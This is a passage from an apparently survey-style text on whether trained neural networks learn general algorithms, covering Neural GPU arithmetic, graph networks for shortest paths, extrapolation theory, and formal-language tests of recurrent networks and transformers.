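A random test could not have separated the common networks from one that had learned to add. A network that loses every carry after six further columns would still get a perfect score on 10,000 random 100-digit sums about 96% of the time. If a network with the general algorithm always passes, a perfect score multiplies the odds in favour of the algorithm by only 1/0.96, or about 1.04. A few sums with carries of length 30 would expose nearly all of the 94%, but not the remaining networks, including the one that reached 112.

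The random tests did rule out some other heuristics. In a 100-digit sum, matching digits are 101 cells apart, whereas in training they were never more than 21 apart. A network that had learned where to find each digit only for particular positions or lengths would have failed. The Neural GPU had apparently learned a general way to line up the digits, but only a heuristic for carrying. That heuristic worked on practically every sum in the random test sets, so the network scored about as well as a complete algorithm would.

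Kant suggested in the 2018 survey that testing a learned program on much larger inputs, or on inputs that seem tricky for other reasons, could practically guarantee that it generalises. The addition results support only the second kind of test. Kant also acknowledged that the corner cases of such programs are nearly impossible to verify, and testers can try only the tricky inputs they think of.

### Small products padded with zeros

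Multiplication networks had similar trouble with carries, and some also failed on single-digit numbers padded with zeros. One decimal network made errors on fewer than 1% of random products of 100-digit numbers, and it multiplied 2 by 2 correctly without padding. When Price and colleagues put 99 zeros in front of each 2, it wrote a run of nonzero digits into the middle of an answer that should have been all zeros followed by a 4. It got 3 times 3 and 3 times 5 right in the same format. Another network, picked at random, failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of padded single digits.

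A random test would almost never contain these inputs, since the chance that two random 100-digit numbers both begin with 99 zeros is 1 in 10^198. The padding errors differed from seed to seed, and averaging the outputs of several networks removed them, so they look like accidents of individual training runs. Averaging did not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on those.

### Larger networks and later variants

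Price and colleagues got the Neural GPU to learn more by training it on simpler tasks first and by making it wider. No network trained on decimal multiplication alone learned it reliably. Networks that first learned multiplication in base 2 and then in base 4 succeeded at every size tried, from 128 to 512 numbers per cell. Across 13 tasks, the share of seeds that passed 99% accuracy on longer inputs rose from 41% with 24 numbers per cell to 53% with 128, and was still 53% with 256. These gains were on ordinary test inputs. The networks in the seed experiment were more than five times as wide as the original, but 94% of them still failed on carries of 7 to 9 digits.

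Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, simplified the design and added gates that move data to a neighbouring cell. They also replaced the smooth functions inside the rule with ones that reach their upper and lower limits exactly. Without this change, networks fitted the training data but generalised poorly. The new version learned binary multiplication in about 800 training steps instead of 30,000. After training on numbers up to 20 bits long, all five networks got over 99% of the output bits right for 200-bit numbers.

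Freivalds and Liepins tested random products and reported no test of long carries, so their results cannot show whether the new design fixes that problem. They also did not claim to have reached a general algorithm, which in their view must "generalize to arbitrary input length without a single error". On 2,000-bit numbers, the best of the five networks got 19 of 1,024 products wrong, and most of the five made a few errors even on short numbers, sometimes on examples from the training set. Two years later, *Neural Shuffle-Exchange Networks* (2019) still described the Neural GPU as the only architecture that could learn multiplication purely from inputs and answers.

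When the numbers are very small, researchers can test every possible input instead of choosing a sample. *NCPU* (2026) did this with trained grids of cells that add binary numbers. Of 13 four-bit adders, 11 were right on all 256 pairs of numbers and two failed on one pair each. Of the 65,536 eight-bit pairs, one adder failed on six and another on seven. An adder with seven errors would get a perfect score on 1,000 random pairs about 90% of the time.

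There are 10^200 pairs of 100-digit numbers, so a test's designer has to choose which hard cases to include and may leave out the ones the network gets wrong. Papazov and colleagues cite the Neural GPU as their reason for using two tests, one on random numbers and one on every pair of numbers made of a single repeated digit, such as 444 and 777. They had reported in an earlier paper, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), that same-digit numbers were the hardest. For binary addition, they rate the Neural GPU at 2,000 bits on the random test and at most 20 on the stricter repeated-digit test.

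But adding numbers with repeated digits never requires a column to pass on a carry from the column to its right. In 999 + 999, every column adds up to 18 and starts its own carry. In 444 + 555, every column adds up to 9 and no carry arises. A network that used only each column and the one to its right would get every such sum right, at any length. The addition failures that Price and colleagues found involved a different kind of sum, such as 999 + 1. The evidence that the networks of Papazov and colleagues handle long carries therefore comes mainly from the proofs about the machines extracted from them.

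## Shortest paths: networks built to match the algorithm

The Neural GPU's design allowed long carries, but training usually produced a heuristic that failed on them. Other researchers have asked which designs make the general algorithm easier to learn. Much of their work concerns shortest paths. The input is a graph, a set of points called nodes with edges of various lengths between them, and the task is to find the shortest distance from one node, the source, to each of the others. The textbook algorithm repeats one simple step, and researchers can build networks whose parts closely match that step.

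### The Bellman-Ford algorithm and graph networks

The Bellman-Ford algorithm keeps an estimated distance for every node. At the start, the source has distance 0 and all other nodes have distance ∞, or in practice some very large number. In each round, the algorithm updates every node v as follows:

new d(v) = min over neighbours u of [ d(u) + w(u, v) ]

Here w(u, v) is the length of the edge between u and v. Each node also counts as its own neighbour at distance 0, so an estimate can never get worse.

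Take a graph with a source S and three other nodes, A, B and C. The edges are S–A with length 4, S–B with length 1, A–B with length 2, A–C with length 1, and B–C with length 5.

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, the estimate for A falls to 3, because the route through B has length 1 + 2. C gets its first estimate, 4 + 1 = 5, from A's old value. In round 3, C's estimate falls to 3 + 1 = 4, using A's new value, and further rounds change nothing. After k rounds, each estimate is the length of the shortest route with at most k edges. A shortest route never has to visit a node twice, so n − 1 rounds are enough for a graph with n nodes.

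A graph network has a similar structure. It keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates all the lists in every layer. For each neighbour of a node, a small network called a module computes a message from the neighbour's numbers and the length of the edge. The layer combines the messages with a fixed operation, such as a sum or a minimum, and another module turns the result into the node's new numbers. All nodes use the same modules, so the network can run on a graph of any size.

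The modules are feedforward networks, which pass their input through a fixed series of layers and keep no state. Each unit in a layer computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The usual type, the ReLU unit, outputs max(0, z).

### Algorithmic alignment

A single large feedforward network could also represent shortest distances, at least for graphs up to a fixed size. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why such networks still learn this kind of task much less well than graph networks. They argued that a graph network only has to learn how to update one estimate from one neighbour, because its layout already contains the loops over neighbours, nodes and rounds. A plain feedforward network has to learn the loops as well.

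They call this match algorithmic alignment, and they measure it by the number of training examples that the modules need. Let C(f, ε, δ) be the smallest number of examples from which a module learns the function f so well that its error on a fresh input is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A network with n modules aligns with a target function g, with value M, if there are functions f₁ to fₙ that meet two conditions. The network has to compute g when these functions take the place of its modules, and

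n × max C(fᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ M

A small M means good alignment, because each module then only has to learn an easy function. Xu and colleagues proved that the network can learn g from M examples, with error on the order of ε and failure probability on the order of δ. The proof assumes that researchers train the modules one after another and supply the correct intermediate results, which is rare in practice.

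The fresh inputs in this definition come from the same distribution as the training examples, so alignment in this sense predicts how much data a network needs within the training range but predicts nothing about extrapolation.

The experiments in the paper are also of this kind. In one task, networks had to give the difference in value between the most and least valuable of several treasures. A feedforward network fitted the training set perfectly but got only 9% of test cases right. When Xu and colleagues sorted the treasures by value first, the task became a single subtraction, and the same type of network got every case right. In a game based on shortest paths, graph networks with seven rounds reached 95%. Those with four rounds reached 94%, although plain Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds for this game. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that an optimised version of the algorithm needs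 fewer rounds. So even where the scores were high and the design matched a known algorithm, the scores did not show which algorithm the network had learned.

### Straight lines beyond the data

All these graph networks added up their messages. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), a second paper by the same six researchers, shows why summing works within the training range and fails outside it.

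In a feedforward network with one layer of ReLU units and an output that adds them up, each unit is either off or linear. Along any straight line through the input space, a unit can switch between the two at most once, so the network's output is a straight line past the last switch. This argument doesn't establish how far out the last switch lies, and a very wide network could have switches far from the data. The paper's first theorem addresses this by showing that, as the input moves a distance t from the origin in some direction v, the slope of the output along v approaches a constant. The difference between the slope and that constant shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), or at worst in proportion to 1/t.

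The theorem covers networks with two layers of weights in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this idealisation, the network is extremely wide and each weight barely changes during training, so the trained function can be worked out mathematically. Real networks are narrower and often deeper, but in the team's experiments their outputs also became almost linear a short distance beyond the training data.

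Such a network cannot follow a curve outside its training range. Suppose it has learned y = x² for inputs between −1 and 1 and continues from there with slope 2. At x = 10, it would output 19 instead of 100. A second theorem, under the same assumptions, states that the network recovers a linear function exactly, on all inputs, if the training examples cover all directions. Examples along a set of perpendicular directions, one for each input dimension, and along their opposites are enough.

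The minimum in the Bellman-Ford update is not linear. A network that can only add up its messages therefore has to approximate it. Xu and colleagues mention one way to do so in their first paper, which for a minimum looks like this:

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −log(e^(−x₁) + … + e^(−xₙ))

If the candidate distances from two neighbours are 3 and 7, the formula gives 2.98. One module would have to learn the exponential function, the layer would add the results, and the next module would have to learn the logarithm. Both functions are smooth, and modules can learn them well within the training range.

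Far outside the training range, the first module is linear, so its message for a distance x is α − βx for some constants α and β. The sum of two messages is then 2α − β(x₁ + x₂), which depends only on the sum of the distances. Distances of 103 and 107 therefore give the next module the same input as 105 and 105, so it cannot output the correct minimum in both cases (103 and 105).

If the layer takes the minimum of its messages instead, the module only has to compute d(u) + w(u, v). This is linear, so the network can extrapolate it. The team generalised this into the "linear algorithmic alignment" hypothesis that a network extrapolates well if its design or input format handles the nonlinear operations and leaves only linear functions for the modules to learn. They proved it for one simple task, finding the maximum degree of a graph (the largest number of edges at any node).

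### Tests with sums, minima and prepared inputs

The team tested the hypothesis on maximum degree, shortest paths and the n-body problem, in which the network predicts the velocities of objects that attract each other by gravity. The tests on graphs changed the graphs' structure and numerical values as well as their size. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the correct answer.

| Task | Design or input | Error within the range | Error outside the range |
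|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | sum | 6.5% | 70.6% |
| Maximum degree | maximum | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path | sum | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Shortest path | minimum | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| n-body | original inputs | 1.2% | 11.0% for new distances, 6.3% for new masses |
| n-body | prepared inputs | 0.7% | 1.5% for new distances, 1.1% for new masses |

Even a suitably designed network needed suitable training graphs. Networks that took the maximum computed maximum degree almost perfectly after training on trees, complete graphs or graphs of mixed structure. After training only on paths, in which the nodes form a single line, their error was 94.5%. Every path with at least three nodes has a maximum degree of 2, so the network could fit the training data without counting edges. The theorem for this task predicts the failure, since it requires the degrees in the training graphs to vary.

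For shortest paths, training on general graphs gave an error of 0.0% outside the training range. Training on complete graphs, which have an edge between every two nodes, gave 8.9%, trees 19.3% and paths 33.6%. The team suspected that networks trained on very sparse or very dense graphs learn degenerate solutions. In a path or tree, only one route connects any two nodes, so the training examples never require choosing between routes.

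These networks failed even though their design could easily represent the algorithm. A failed extrapolation test may therefore be due to the training examples, as with the Neural GPU, whose training data contained hardly any long carries.

### Larger numbers and built-in arithmetic

The theory applies to larger numbers as well as larger graphs. Addition is linear, so a feedforward network could in principle learn it exactly from examples in a limited range. But pairs of positive numbers do not cover all directions, so the theorem does not guarantee that a network trained on them will learn addition exactly. Mylonas and Spyropoulos cite work by Klindt (2023) on networks that add real numbers accurately within the training range but do not learn the exact rule and fail beyond that range.

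Multiplication is not linear, so a designer who wants a network to extrapolate it has to build in some of the arithmetic. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* gives logarithms as an example, since log(ab) = log a + log b. If the network takes the logarithm of its inputs, applies a learned linear step and then takes the exponential, it computes

exp(p log a + q log b) = a^p × b^q

With p = q = 1 this is the product, and with p = 1 and q = −1 it is the quotient. Trask and colleagues used this approach in the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit of 2018. One branch of the unit adds and subtracts, another multiplies and divides using logarithms, and a learned gate between 0 and 1 mixes the two. The design pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1. The second branch takes the logarithm of the absolute value, so it loses the sign and would give 6 for −2 × 3.

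Testing such a unit on larger numbers reveals small errors in its weights. Suppose training ends with p = q = 0.99. The unit then gives 95.5 for 10 × 10, an error of 4.5%, and about 871,000 for 1,000 × 1,000, an error of 13%. The relative error grows with the size of the numbers, so a unit that stays accurate on very large ones must have weights very close to the exact values.

Training may not find the right operation even when the network has it available. Madsen and Johansen later trained such units many times with different seeds, and the units did not reliably learn to extrapolate, particularly in multiplication. Here, too, a single successful run is weak evidence about the design, because other seeds may fail.

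The prepared inputs in the n-body experiment do more of the calculation in advance than logarithms do. The original inputs were each object's mass, position and velocity. The team then added a number to the link between each pair of objects, equal to the mass of the attracting object times the difference in position, divided by the cube of the distance. This is the law of gravity, apart from a constant. The number can be calculated from the masses and positions, so it adds no information, but with it the network only had to add up the contributions, scale them and add the result to the old velocity. Its success outside the training range is evidence that it learned the right scale, but not that it could have found the law. With the original inputs its errors were larger, which suggests that it had not found the law.

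### A proof for graphs of any size

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that a network must run Bellman-Ford on all graphs if it takes minima, has few enough weights, and fits a small set of training graphs closely enough.

They introduce the idea with a network that has only five adjustable numbers, a, b, c, p and q, and performs one round:

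new d(v) = ReLU( c × min over u of ReLU( a d(u) + b w(u, v) + p ) + q )

If a, b and c are 1 and p and q are 0, the formula is the Bellman-Ford update. Other values work too, as long as ca = cb = 1 and cp + q = 0. Since each ReLU is either off or linear, the formula can behave in only a few ways, and eight graphs with one or two edges each are enough to rule out the wrong ones. If the error is below ε/20 at every node of these eight graphs, the output on any other graph is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the right answer, plus or minus a further ε.

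A larger network has many more weights, which could fit the training graphs and do something else on other graphs. Nerem and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training error, equal to a constant η times the number of weights and constants that are not zero. For a network with L layers, whose modules have m layers each, their proof for K rounds of Bellman-Ford goes as follows:

1. The network can perform K rounds exactly with mL + mK + K nonzero parameters. With two rounds, two layers and two-layer modules, this makes ten.
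2. No network with fewer nonzero parameters can fit the chosen training graphs. One of these graphs, for example, forces the network to use both the neighbour's distance and the edge length in K different layers.
3. If the total loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, and ε is smaller than η, the network cannot afford even one additional parameter. With so few, each round can only take the form μ × min[ h(u) + ν w(u, v) ], where h(u) is the neighbour's current value and μ and ν are two constants.
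4. The other training graphs are paths with specially chosen edge lengths, and fitting them forces these constants close to the values that Bellman-Ford requires.

The output for every node of every graph is then within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct K-round distance, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. Edge lengths must be nonnegative, and their total must stay below the large number that represents infinity.

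The guarantee covers graphs of any size but only a fixed number of rounds. A two-layer network finds the shortest route with at most two edges, even in a graph of a million nodes. For longer routes, the network has to run repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input, and small errors can build up.

Nerem and colleagues tried this with networks trained on two rounds. Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of nonzero parameters, because that number changes in jumps, so they penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead. They used random graphs with about five neighbours per node to compare these networks with one of the same design trained without the penalty. The scores are relative errors, so lower is better.

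| Network and rounds | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 2 rounds | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| No penalty, 6 rounds | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Penalty, 2 rounds | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Penalty, 6 rounds | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

With two rounds, neither network got worse as the graphs grew, so someone who tested only larger graphs might have concluded that both had learned the algorithm, one slightly less precisely. After three runs in a row, the error of the network without the penalty grew to three to five times its earlier size, while the other network's error stayed about the same. Longer routes were the harder test here because they require more steps, whereas larger graphs with short routes only require the same few steps at more nodes.

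The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a loss close enough to the minimum. But the lowest possible loss is known, so researchers can compare it with a trained network's loss. If the two are close enough, the theorem's guarantee applies, however the network was trained. Cai and colleagues similarly used a finite set of checks to prove the recursive networks of 2017 correct.

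Most of the graphs that Nerem and colleagues chose are paths, which were among the worst training graphs in the earlier experiments. Paths work better here because of their edge lengths and the penalty. Of the many functions that give the right distances along a path, very few use the smallest possible number of parameters.

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) reduced the training set to K + 1 paths and replaced the count of nonzero parameters with a penalty that gradient descent can minimise. However, their network must have exactly K layers, and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with K. They also proved a more general theorem that covers minimum spanning trees and some other problems, but for most of these it shows only that a sufficient training set exists, without a practical way to construct it. Like Nerem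 and colleagues, they did not prove that gradient descent finds the right solution. In their experiments on shortest paths, the error did not grow when graph size increased from 64 to 1,024 nodes.

Wittig and colleagues also proved that some networks cannot learn the task from any amount of data. A standard graph network needs the source node to be marked, because otherwise it may be unable to distinguish nodes at different distances from the source. On graphs of 64 nodes, a network that could not single out a node had a test error of 0.97, compared with 0.0035 for one that could. Such a failure is evidence about the information available to the network, and only weak evidence about its training.

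*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) obtains exact results for a wider class of algorithms, including Bellman-Ford, on graphs with a fixed limit on the number of edges per node. For Bellman-Ford, the graph's size is also limited, because each node needs a unique ID and the network stores these IDs in a fixed number of bits.

### What is left to learn

In the networks that take minima, the designers built in the loops and the minimum, which is the algorithm's only nonlinear operation. Training still had to produce the remaining step, adding the neighbour's distance and the edge length with equal weight. Success on larger graphs is good evidence that the networks learned this step precisely, but it cannot show that gradient descent would find the minimum if it were not built in. The networks that use sums could have learned to compute a minimum, but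 they learned approximations that failed outside the training range.

A design that leaves room for few heuristics makes the algorithm more likely before any test, so most of the confidence after a pass comes from the design rather than the test. However, Nerem and colleagues trained networks with and without a penalty, and although both took minima, their errors differed on a more varied set of test graphs with up to 200 nodes. The error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. Passing that test was therefore informative even among networks with the right operation built in.

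Still, this network saw only the distances after K rounds, whereas the Neural Programmer-Interpreter was trained on traces that showed every step. Whether the designers built in the minimum operation or the network learned it makes little difference to someone who wants a reliable component for a larger system, but it matters when people cite the result as evidence that neural networks discover algorithms.

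### A shortcut that a large test missed

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) score the connections between units in networks of this kind by how much each contributes to the answer, then extract a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task alone. They trained a network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford, as Nerem and colleagues had. Out of 18,240 connections, they recovered a circuit with exactly the ten parameters that the proof predicts. The circuit alone had an error of 0.0545 on the test graphs, slightly lower than the whole network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raised the remaining network's error to about 21,871.

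They then trained a network to report both the distances and which nodes could be reached from the source within two steps. The algorithm for the second task is breadth-first search, which marks the source and then, in each round, marks all neighbours of the marked nodes. The training graphs had at most six nodes, and the network's accuracy on reachability was 100% on hundreds of test graphs with up to 200 nodes.

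The circuit showed that the network did not spread any marks. It computed the answer from its own estimate of the distance:

reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × internal distance

Unreachable nodes keep the starting value of 1,000, so they get a very low score, while nearby nodes get a positive one. If the network counts a node as reachable whenever its score is above zero, the boundary lies at an internal distance of about 9, and a node that is reachable over very long edges would be classed as unreachable. This rule is a heuristic, because reachability doesn't depend on edge lengths. It worked on every test graph, and He and colleagues call the shortcut "invisible even to a large out-of-distribution test set".

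The formula suggests that a test on small graphs with longer edges could expose the heuristic. As with the Neural GPU's carries, larger random inputs did not include the cases where the heuristic fails. Knowing how the heuristic works makes such cases much easier to construct.

### Benchmarks with many algorithms

Researchers now often test graph networks on CLRS, a collection of 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Training usually includes hints, the intermediate results of each step. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) explains that the test problems are much larger than those in training.

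He and colleagues also trained a single network on seven graph tasks from this collection. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% on the validation graphs to 98% on the test graphs for breadth-first search, from 94% to 83% for Bellman-Ford, from 81% to 48% for Prim's algorithm (which finds the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes), and from 71% to 36% for depth-first search. Depth-first search follows one route at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck, which is a poor match for a network that updates all nodes in parallel. On two other tasks, accuracy was higher on the test graphs, in one case rising from 79% to 88%. The two sets of graphs must therefore differ in ways that make some tasks easier, so the change in accuracy between them does not measure extrapolation alone.

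Hints do not prevent shortcuts. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes solutions that do well on small graphs but fail on large ones, and traces them to the state that a recurrent network carries from step to step. An earlier design, ForgetNet, discards this history for much the same reason that Cai and colleagues reset the state of their recursive networks at every call. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* also notes that some standard networks are given, at test time, the number of steps the correct algorithm takes on each input. These networks do not have to learn when to stop, so their scores are not evidence that they could. Other tests give the network less help. *FloydNet* (2026), for example, uses no hints at test time and extends the problems to size 256.

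*Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) follows earlier work in treating success on CLRS as evidence that a network solves problems in a way that matches the algorithm's steps. A high score on larger graphs is not enough to support that inference. The reachability network scored perfectly on graphs more than thirty times the size of its training graphs, even though its method had almost nothing in common with breadth-first search.

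## Counting, nesting and parity: tests on formal languages

Researchers who want to test extrapolation on very simple tasks, without building any of the algorithm into the network, often use formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that an exact rule picks out from all possible strings of certain symbols. The network reads a string and has to decide whether it belongs to the set, or has to predict which symbols could come next. Much of this research uses three examples:

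- Equal runs: some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb.
- Balanced brackets: every bracket that opens also closes, and none closes before it opens, as in (()()).
- Parity: strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s.

A formal language's rule determines whether a string of any length belongs to it, so experimenters can always generate longer inputs with known answers. Mathematicians also know how much memory each language requires. For parity, the network only has to remember whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. For equal runs of a's and b's, it has to count the a's, and the count has no upper limit.

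The choice of test strings still matters. Only 1.6% of all strings of 20 brackets are balanced, so a rule that rejects everything would be right 98.4% of the time, and 99.8% of the time at 100 brackets. Experimenters can avoid this problem by including near misses, such as 50 a's followed by 51 b's, or by checking the network's prediction of the next symbol at every step. Parity is a demanding test even on random strings, because changing any one symbol changes the answer. A rule that ignores a single position is right only half the time, so a network cannot score well by handling only the common cases, as the Neural GPU did with short carries.

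### Recurrent networks that count

Recurrent networks learned such languages well before the program-learning networks of 2014. In early work, a simple recurrent network processed one such language by counting up and down. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) built on that result, and some of its networks could also copy and store their counts.

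Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, trained LSTMs on strings made of two equal runs of symbols, and on a harder language with three equal runs, of a's, b's and c's. According to *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018), they trained each network to full convergence on runs up to a certain length, then tested it on a larger range of lengths. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, list the best results. With two runs, an LSTM trained on lengths of up to 30 handled lengths of up to 1,000. With three runs, training on lengths of up to 40 was enough to handle up to 500. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, changed the training method and needed only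 the ten shortest examples of the three-run language to reach lengths of 1,000 and more.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explained how an LSTM can count. Each number c in its memory changes at every symbol according to

new c = f × old c + i × candidate

where f and i are gates between 0 and 1, and the candidate lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are at 1, and the candidate is +1 for every a and −1 for every b, then c is the number of a's that still lack a matching b. The gates and the candidate only have to sit at their extreme values, which training can reach fairly easily.

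The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular alternative to the LSTM, cannot do this. Like the Neural GPU, it replaces each old value with a weighted average of that value and a candidate. The candidate lies between −1 and 1, so the average stays in that range. Weiss and colleagues expected a GRU to learn to count up to about the largest number seen in training, but not far beyond it.

Weiss and colleagues trained small LSTM and GRU networks on runs of a's followed by equal runs of b's, with up to 100 symbols in each run. The LSTM was right up to runs of 256. Beyond that, it rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one b too many, and the discrepancy grew with the length. The GRU started making this mistake at runs of 39, well inside its training range. A plot of the LSTM's memory as it read 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's clearly showed it counting, although it gave the wrong answer.

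The drift occurs because the gates don't quite reach their extreme values. Suppose each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98. After n of each, 0.01 × n is left over, which at n = 100 is about enough for one extra b. The real network was more precise. If it went wrong once the leftover reached half a unit, the mismatch was about 0.002 per pair of symbols.

Weiss and colleagues concluded that the LSTM had learned the essence of counting but carried it out imprecisely. The plots and the pattern of errors are better evidence for this than any score. The network scored 100% on a random test that included near misses, with runs of up to about 200 symbols, but would have failed a test on runs of 1,000. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of what it had learned.

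Lan and colleagues rule out the computer's limited precision as the cause of these failures, because the networks often fail at counts in the low hundreds and even 16-bit numbers can hold much larger values. They also cite work by El-Naggar and colleagues, in which LSTMs trained on balanced brackets failed at lengths below 1,000. An earlier study had tested such networks only up to length 100 and concluded that they had learned the language. For some simpler recurrent networks, El-Naggar and colleagues showed that the weights for exact counting are not an optimum of the usual training objective, so more training on the same objective would not remove the drift.

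A different training objective can help. Lan and colleagues favour minimum description length, which rewards a network for being simple as well as for fitting the data. In their earlier work, a network trained this way on 500 strings, with runs of up to 22 symbols, learned to handle equal runs of any length, a claim they supported by analysing the network itself. The method failed on some languages, possibly because the search for a good network got stuck. The objective resembles the penalty that Nerem and colleagues used for shortest paths, since both discourage rules that fit the training data but fail elsewhere.

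Lan and colleagues also warn that a network can score well without counting. In a string of a's followed by an equal number of b's, the remaining b's and the end of the string are predictable once the first b appears. A network that always predicts another b gets only the end wrong. With 100 of each letter, it would be right on 99 of 100 predictions, and its accuracy would rise with the length of the string.

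### Fifteen tasks and five kinds of network

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the rules that generate them, and each level corresponds to a kind of memory. Regular languages, such as parity, need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages may also need a stack. Context-sensitive languages may need a tape, which a machine can read and write anywhere. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks to test whether this ranking predicts which networks extrapolate.

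In most tasks, the network had to turn one string into another, for example by reversing it. Delétang and colleagues preferred this to asking whether a string belongs to a language, because there is no general way to choose a sufficient set of strings that do not belong. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They scored each network by the share of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test lengths, and counted 90% as a pass. For each kind of network, they reported the best result from ten seeds and several settings.

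The table shows seven of the tasks. Guessing would score 50%, or 20% on bucket sort.

| Task | Simple recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Even pairs (are the first and last symbols equal?) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
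| Binary addition | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| Bucket sort (sort symbols of a few kinds) | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Across all 15 tasks, simple recurrent networks passed only the four regular ones. Networks with a stack passed seven tasks and those with a tape passed eleven, largely as the hierarchy predicts. LSTMs passed the regular tasks and bucket sort, which is context-sensitive but requires only counting how often each symbol occurs. Transformers passed only even pairs and bucket sort.

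Some of these failures are weak evidence about learning. None of these networks can perform enough steps to multiply long numbers by the method taught in school. A simple recurrent network cannot reverse arbitrarily long strings because its fixed-size state cannot store them.

Delétang and colleagues also examined some of the networks that passed. In a recurrent network trained on parity, the internal states fell into four groups, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read. A stack network that reversed strings pushed each symbol onto the stack until the input ended, then popped them off one by one. On parity, the same kind of network did not use its stack to store anything. Delétang and colleagues regard success on much longer inputs as strong evidence that a network has learned the correct algorithm, but they say they cannot strictly claim correctness at every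 length without extracting the procedure from the network. Their scores also reflect the best each kind of network can learn rather than what a typical training run produces, and for the Neural GPU the two were quite different.

Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers failed because longer inputs contain unfamiliar positions, but this cannot be the whole explanation. It is reasonable for reversing strings, which depends entirely on order. In a transformer trained on that task, the values inside the first layer looked normal at length 50 but completely different at length 150. Parity, however, does not depend on order, and one of the five versions of the transformer they tried had no positional encoding. Even the best version scored only 52% on parity.

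### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues offered another explanation in the paper with the counting experiment described earlier. They started from RASP, a programming language designed to match what a transformer can compute. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L (L for "learnable"), allows only small whole numbers and restricts how programs use positions. A program can check which of two positions comes first or move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot, for example, calculate the middle of the input.

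They conjectured that a transformer that performs nearly perfectly within its training range is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. It can do so with a simple method, one that a short RASP-L program can express.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on other inputs.

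The conjecture rests on the idea that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data. Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict success and do not insist that trained networks contain these programs.

Researchers found short programs for counting upwards, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols, and transformers extrapolated on all four tasks. They found no simple program for parity, ordinary addition, or copying a string of only two symbols, and transformers failed on all three.

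The two copying tasks show how small the difference between tasks can be. If no symbol occurs twice, the network can find the symbol it has just written in the input and write the one that follows. If the input is a long mixture of a's and b's, that symbol occurs in many places, so the network has to keep track of its exact position in the input.

On parity, accuracy was no better than chance once strings were five symbols longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues had trained these transformers on every position by filling the input window with several examples at a time and shifting them around, so the failure cannot be due to untrained positions.

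Zhou and colleagues then let the network write out intermediate steps. They put a letter in front of each bit of the input, and the network had to write down the letter of each 1 along with the parity so far. Each step now required only finding the next 1 and switching between even and odd. Most networks trained on strings of more than 35 bits then made no errors on strings of 50. The obstacle had been the number of successive operations the network can perform before it answers. The experimenters had removed one specific constraint and run the test again, as Firestone's argument about the chimpanzee requires.

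Writing out intermediate steps does not always help a model extrapolate. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, Zhou and colleagues also tried steps that would seem natural to a person but that no short RASP-L program can produce. Extrapolation got worse, even when they scored only the final answer.

### C-RASP and brackets nested four deep

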